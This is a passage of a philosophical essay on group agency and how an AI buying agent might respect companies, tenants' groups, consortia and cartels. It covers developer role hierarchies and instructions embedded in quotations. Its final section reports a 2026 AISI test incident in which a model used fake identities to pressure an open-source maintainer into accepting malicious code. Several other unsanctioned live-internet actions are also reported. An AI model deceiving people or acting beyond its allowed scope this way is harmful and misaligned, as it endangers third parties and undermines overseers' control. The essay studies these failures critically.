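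Such conflicts make it harder to say what it means to respect a company. Suppose Tarn asks an AI consultant to reorganise its workshops so that no engineer ever learns enough to leave and start a rival firm. Tarn's board has voted for the plan and its managers will carry it out, so by the functional criterion the decision is clearly the company's own. An AI that considered only Tarn's boundary would have no reason to hesitate. If it also considered the engineers, it would notice that the plan would make Tarn more of an agent by making them less so. Kulveit hopes a future theory could express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, but knows of none that does.

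The larger agent isn't always the stronger one. Kulveit mentions a university's Tea Appreciation Society, a superagent that poses little threat to anyone's autonomy.

### Agency and moral standing

An AI could identify every agent correctly and still not know how to treat them, because agency is neither sufficient nor necessary for deserving respect. Switching off Pettit's robot doesn't wrong it, although it is an agent. A man in a coma doesn't make or carry out plans, but he has as strong a claim to protection as anyone.

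List and Pettit don't think that a group's agency gives it the standing of an individual person. They think group agents are real, but they are also *normative individualists*, who hold that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings. Companies may have rights, but only if this makes people better off. List takes a similar approach to AI systems. He thinks they might qualify for limited rights, as corporations do, and that there could be a case for a stronger moral status if they ever became conscious, which he considers very hypothetical.

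Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, objects to List and Pettit's view of the value of granting groups legal rights. Their individualism requires them to show that each right benefits somebody. That is easy for a tenants' association that wants to hold its own bank account, but much harder for a large company that wants to keep its safety tests secret. List and Pettit can reply that their view already allows for such failures, since a group should not have a right that does people more harm than good. This reply is consistent, but it means that nobody can infer a group's rights from the fact that it is an agent.

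Carol Rovane (2014) makes a deeper criticism, calling the combination of realism about groups with individualism about people "unstable and untenable". In her view, the rational unity that makes something an agent always takes effort and will. People can achieve it across a whole human life, within part of one, or across a group. When a group achieves it, its members usually can't also achieve it across their whole lives.

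At work, Tarn's sales manager reasons from the company's costs and targets, and she sets aside her sympathy for the tenants who will eventually pay for the boilers. In the evening she may sign a petition about their rents. On Rovane's account, her working hours may belong to the company's point of view and her evenings to another. List and Pettit treat her as a natural person whose interests come first, and they derive the company's rights from those interests. If she is not a single rational agent, they need some other reason to put her interests first.

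List and Pettit can hold that groups are agents and still put the claims of individuals first, because they can base that priority on the capacity to suffer. A sales manager may take up many points of view in a day, but the same woman has the headache throughout. Pettit can't also base the priority on a person's ability to make and keep promises, which he emphasizes, because a company can do that too.

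Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener argue in *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021) that we can owe organisations some things, such as keeping our promises to them and being grateful for their help, but not everything that we owe to people. Organisations have no right to vote and no weighty right to life. This view fits ordinary practice well. If a landlord promises a tenants' association that he will consult it before raising rents, the promise still seems to hold five years later, when everyone who heard it has moved out. A strict individualist can say that the new tenants are relying on it as well, but the landlord can know that he is bound without finding out who is relying on it. Yet nobody has to mourn the association if the tenants decide to dissolve it.

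### One buyer, five groups

A landlord needs boilers for a block of 200 flats he owns in Britain. He lets an AI agent compare suppliers, negotiate and sign contracts up to a fixed sum. The agent soon has to deal with five groups.

Tarn, which makes the boilers, has a sales department and a pricing committee. Its sales manager refuses to go below £1,300. An engineer answering technical questions mentions that she thinks the company would take less. The AI may reasonably keep negotiating, but it can't treat her remark as an offer, because nobody at Tarn will act on it. If it posed as a colleague to get the real figure out of her, it would be going behind the company's back as well as deceiving her.

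*Tarn Fitting* is a subsidiary that installs the boilers. It employs fitters but no managers, and its directors sign what Tarn's head office sends them. If head office agrees to start in March, the AI doesn't need to negotiate the date again with the subsidiary. It does need the subsidiary's name on the contract, because otherwise the company the landlord wants to sue may never have promised him anything. His contract would be with whichever company signed it, even if competition law treated the two as one undertaking.

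Nine small landlords combine their orders through an unregistered *purchasing consortium* to get a discount. An elected committee decides who may join, and the members have promised to buy only at the price it negotiates. The AI could ask the committee to admit the landlord, or it could quietly pay one member to order 200 extra boilers and pass them on.

*A tenants' group* in the block is unregistered too. It has an elected secretary, and its members decided at their monthly meeting to oppose any winter work unless the landlord provides temporary heaters. The AI could negotiate with the secretary, or write to each tenant separately and offer them £50 to accept a date in January.

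Tarn belongs to *a cartel* with three other manufacturers. The four secretly fix prices, assign each other quotas and fine anyone who undercuts the rest. The AI doesn't know this, but it notices that all four quotations went up by 6 per cent in the same week.

The table shows what the AI would respect in each case if it considered only agency, only legal personality, or only the members' interests.

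| | Agency | Legal personality | Members' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Decisions by the people who can commit it | Its property, contracts and trade secrets | Wages and returns |
| Tarn Fitting | Nothing separate while head office decides for it | Its own contracts and debts | Safe work for its fitters |
| Consortium | Its committee's decision about who may join | Nothing for the group; each landlord's contracts | The discount |
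| Tenants' group | The position its meeting adopted | Nothing for the group; each tenant's lease | Heat and privacy in their homes |
| Cartel | Its quotas and agreed prices | Nothing for the cartel; each maker's property and contracts | Extra profits at customers' expense |

In Tarn's case, all three considerations lead to the same conclusion, so an AI could rely on any of them. In the tenants' case, they lead to different conclusions. An AI that looked only at legal personality would conclude that the tenants' group doesn't exist, and so that the offers of £50 are harmless private bargains. An AI that looked only at interests might calculate that most tenants would rather have £50 and a cold week than wait until spring. It could be right, but it would have decided a question that the tenants had already set up their own way to decide.

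But the tenants' group can't decide everything for every tenant. Suppose it accepts a date in January after all, and a man on the third floor with a bad chest still doesn't want to lose his heating. He may never have joined the group. Even if he did, letting a meeting bargain about dates doesn't mean he agreed to risk his health. The AI needs the group's agreement to the general plan, but it should still ask him about his own flat.

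### Cartels, families and invented tenants

An AI that respected every group agent would have to leave the cartel alone. It would not tempt Tarn with a secret order at a lower price, because that would undermine a decision the cartel had properly reached. That is plainly wrong. The AI should tell the landlord about the suspicious quotations, so that he can report them, and look for a manufacturer willing to break with the cartel. Tarn still has rights of its own, so the AI may not break into its servers to look for evidence, even though Tarn is guilty.

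Defenders of the criterion can say that it was only meant to identify agents, and that the harm to customers settles how to treat the cartel. That is fair, but it means an AI can't use the criterion alone to decide which boundaries to respect. The consortium shows this too, because it also stops its members from bargaining separately over price and might pass List and Pettit's test by about the same margin as the cartel. The two differ in how they affect everybody else, and even a buying group could do harm if it grew large enough to dictate terms.

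The criterion also leaves out groups that deserve consideration. One of the flats houses a couple, their teenage son and a grandfather. They argue about most things and have no procedure for making decisions, so they are probably not a group agent. If only group agency mattered, the AI could send its questions to whichever of them was easiest to persuade, and the son might agree to let strangers into his grandfather's bedroom at eight in the morning. Critch's fence around the family's yard protects people like these without requiring them to be organised. Informal groups such as the bathers are in a similar position. An AI could break their chain by distracting one of them for a moment, and the fact that the chain isn't an agent wouldn't excuse this.

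The criterion is also harder to check than the register, where the AI buyer can look Tarn up in a second. The buyer sees emails, quotations and a website, but not minutes or private conversations. To run the causal test of collective agency on Tarn, it would have to interfere with the company to find out whether it was allowed to.

Still, the AI can't learn from the register whom to talk to about the heaters. The best argument for the criterion is that it helps to find the people whose agreement counts. If a group can settle on a position and its members will stand by it, an AI can negotiate with the group and rely on the result. If the group can't, as with the coalition that bombed Libya before NATO took command, the AI knows that one member's agreement doesn't commit the others and that it has to ask them separately. Either way, the AI couldn't have learned this from the group's legal status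 or from an estimate of everyone's interests.

Conversability is also practical, because an outsider can test it by talking. The AI can ask the secretary whether her answer commits the tenants, who could overrule her, and what happens if somebody refuses to open the door. It can begin with a small agreement, such as access to the boiler room on Tuesday, and see whether anyone keeps it. A sensible human buyer would do the same, and none of this requires access to anything private.

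Language models have made it easier to fake what a group says. With little effort, someone could use one to invent a secretary who answers every question fluently and forty tenants who write in to support her. The other half of Pettit's test, that members live up to what the spokesperson says, is harder to fake when it involves physical acts such as opening real doors. An AI that deals with a group entirely online may never be able to check this, and should be less confident about what it is dealing with.

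### Rules that go by role

Current developers don't ask their models to work out which groups are agents before deciding whom to obey. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models assigns authority to Anthropic, to *operators*, who build products with Claude, and to *users*, who talk to it. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it is an operator or a user, and a company, an individual or another AI could fill either role. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise has a chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions and a developer's instructions above a user's. By default, text from a web page or a tool has no authority to instruct the model.

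These rules solve one of the AI buyer's problems. If Tarn sends a quotation that includes an instruction to accept it immediately, the AI should treat that instruction as information about Tarn. This applies whether Tarn is a group agent, a legal person or one person acting alone, because only the landlord gives the AI instructions.

But whose instructions an AI follows is a different question from whose consent it needs. The tenants have no authority over the AI buyer, but it still shouldn't mislead them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. That is good advice, but it leaves open whether the other side in this case is the tenants' group or 200 separate tenants.

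Roles can also conceal a disagreement. Suppose the landlord is a housing company, and its finance director and its head of maintenance use the same account. One tells the AI to buy the cheapest boiler, and the other tells it to buy the most reliable. The AI sees a single operator. Anthropic's constitution allows for different people to have authority over different subjects, but somebody has to tell the AI how that authority is divided. If nobody has, the AI needs to find out how the company settles such conflicts, which is the functional question applied to its own employer. Usually it is sensible to point out the contradiction and ask.

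### The attack on a software project

Knowing whom it is dealing with helps only if an AI then takes them into account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Some agents began acting against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that outsiders can propose changes to. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the model used fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

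The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Flaws in the test partly explain the models' behaviour. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they thought models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction.

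AISI was uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that it was acting against real people. The model might have mistaken the project for part of the exercise, or recognised it as real software but given no thought to the people behind it. If either happened, a better way of recognising whose project it was might have prevented the attack.

The fake identities count against the second possibility. Such pressure works only on somebody who can refuse, so the model was acting as if it knew it needed the maintainer's approval. It may still have believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, it was wrong about whether the maintainer was real, and the functional criterion doesn't help with that mistake.

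In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws lessons about model behaviour and oversight. Other developers have similar problems. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

None of the boundary proposals would have helped much unless the model was disposed to follow them. The infiltration measure might have missed the pressure on the maintainer, because the messages arrived the same way honest ones do. It also did not matter whether the project was a group agent. Some open-source projects have elected committees and written rules, and others have one tired volunteer, but in either case a person was there to say yes or no. The fake identities were meant to deceive that person into saying yes,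 and to pass off one AI's wishes as the opinion of several people, a kind of forgery that makes groups hard to recognise online.

The incident does suggest a danger in giving an AI a flexible criterion. When Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, it found that Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. A model strongly disposed to finish its task may be biased towards concluding that whatever stands in the way isn't an agent. The functional criterion makes that conclusion easy to reach, since almost any small project can look too disorganised to be an agent. The conclusion is harder to reach about a company listed in the register, and a model should never be able to reach it about a maintainer who is a human being.
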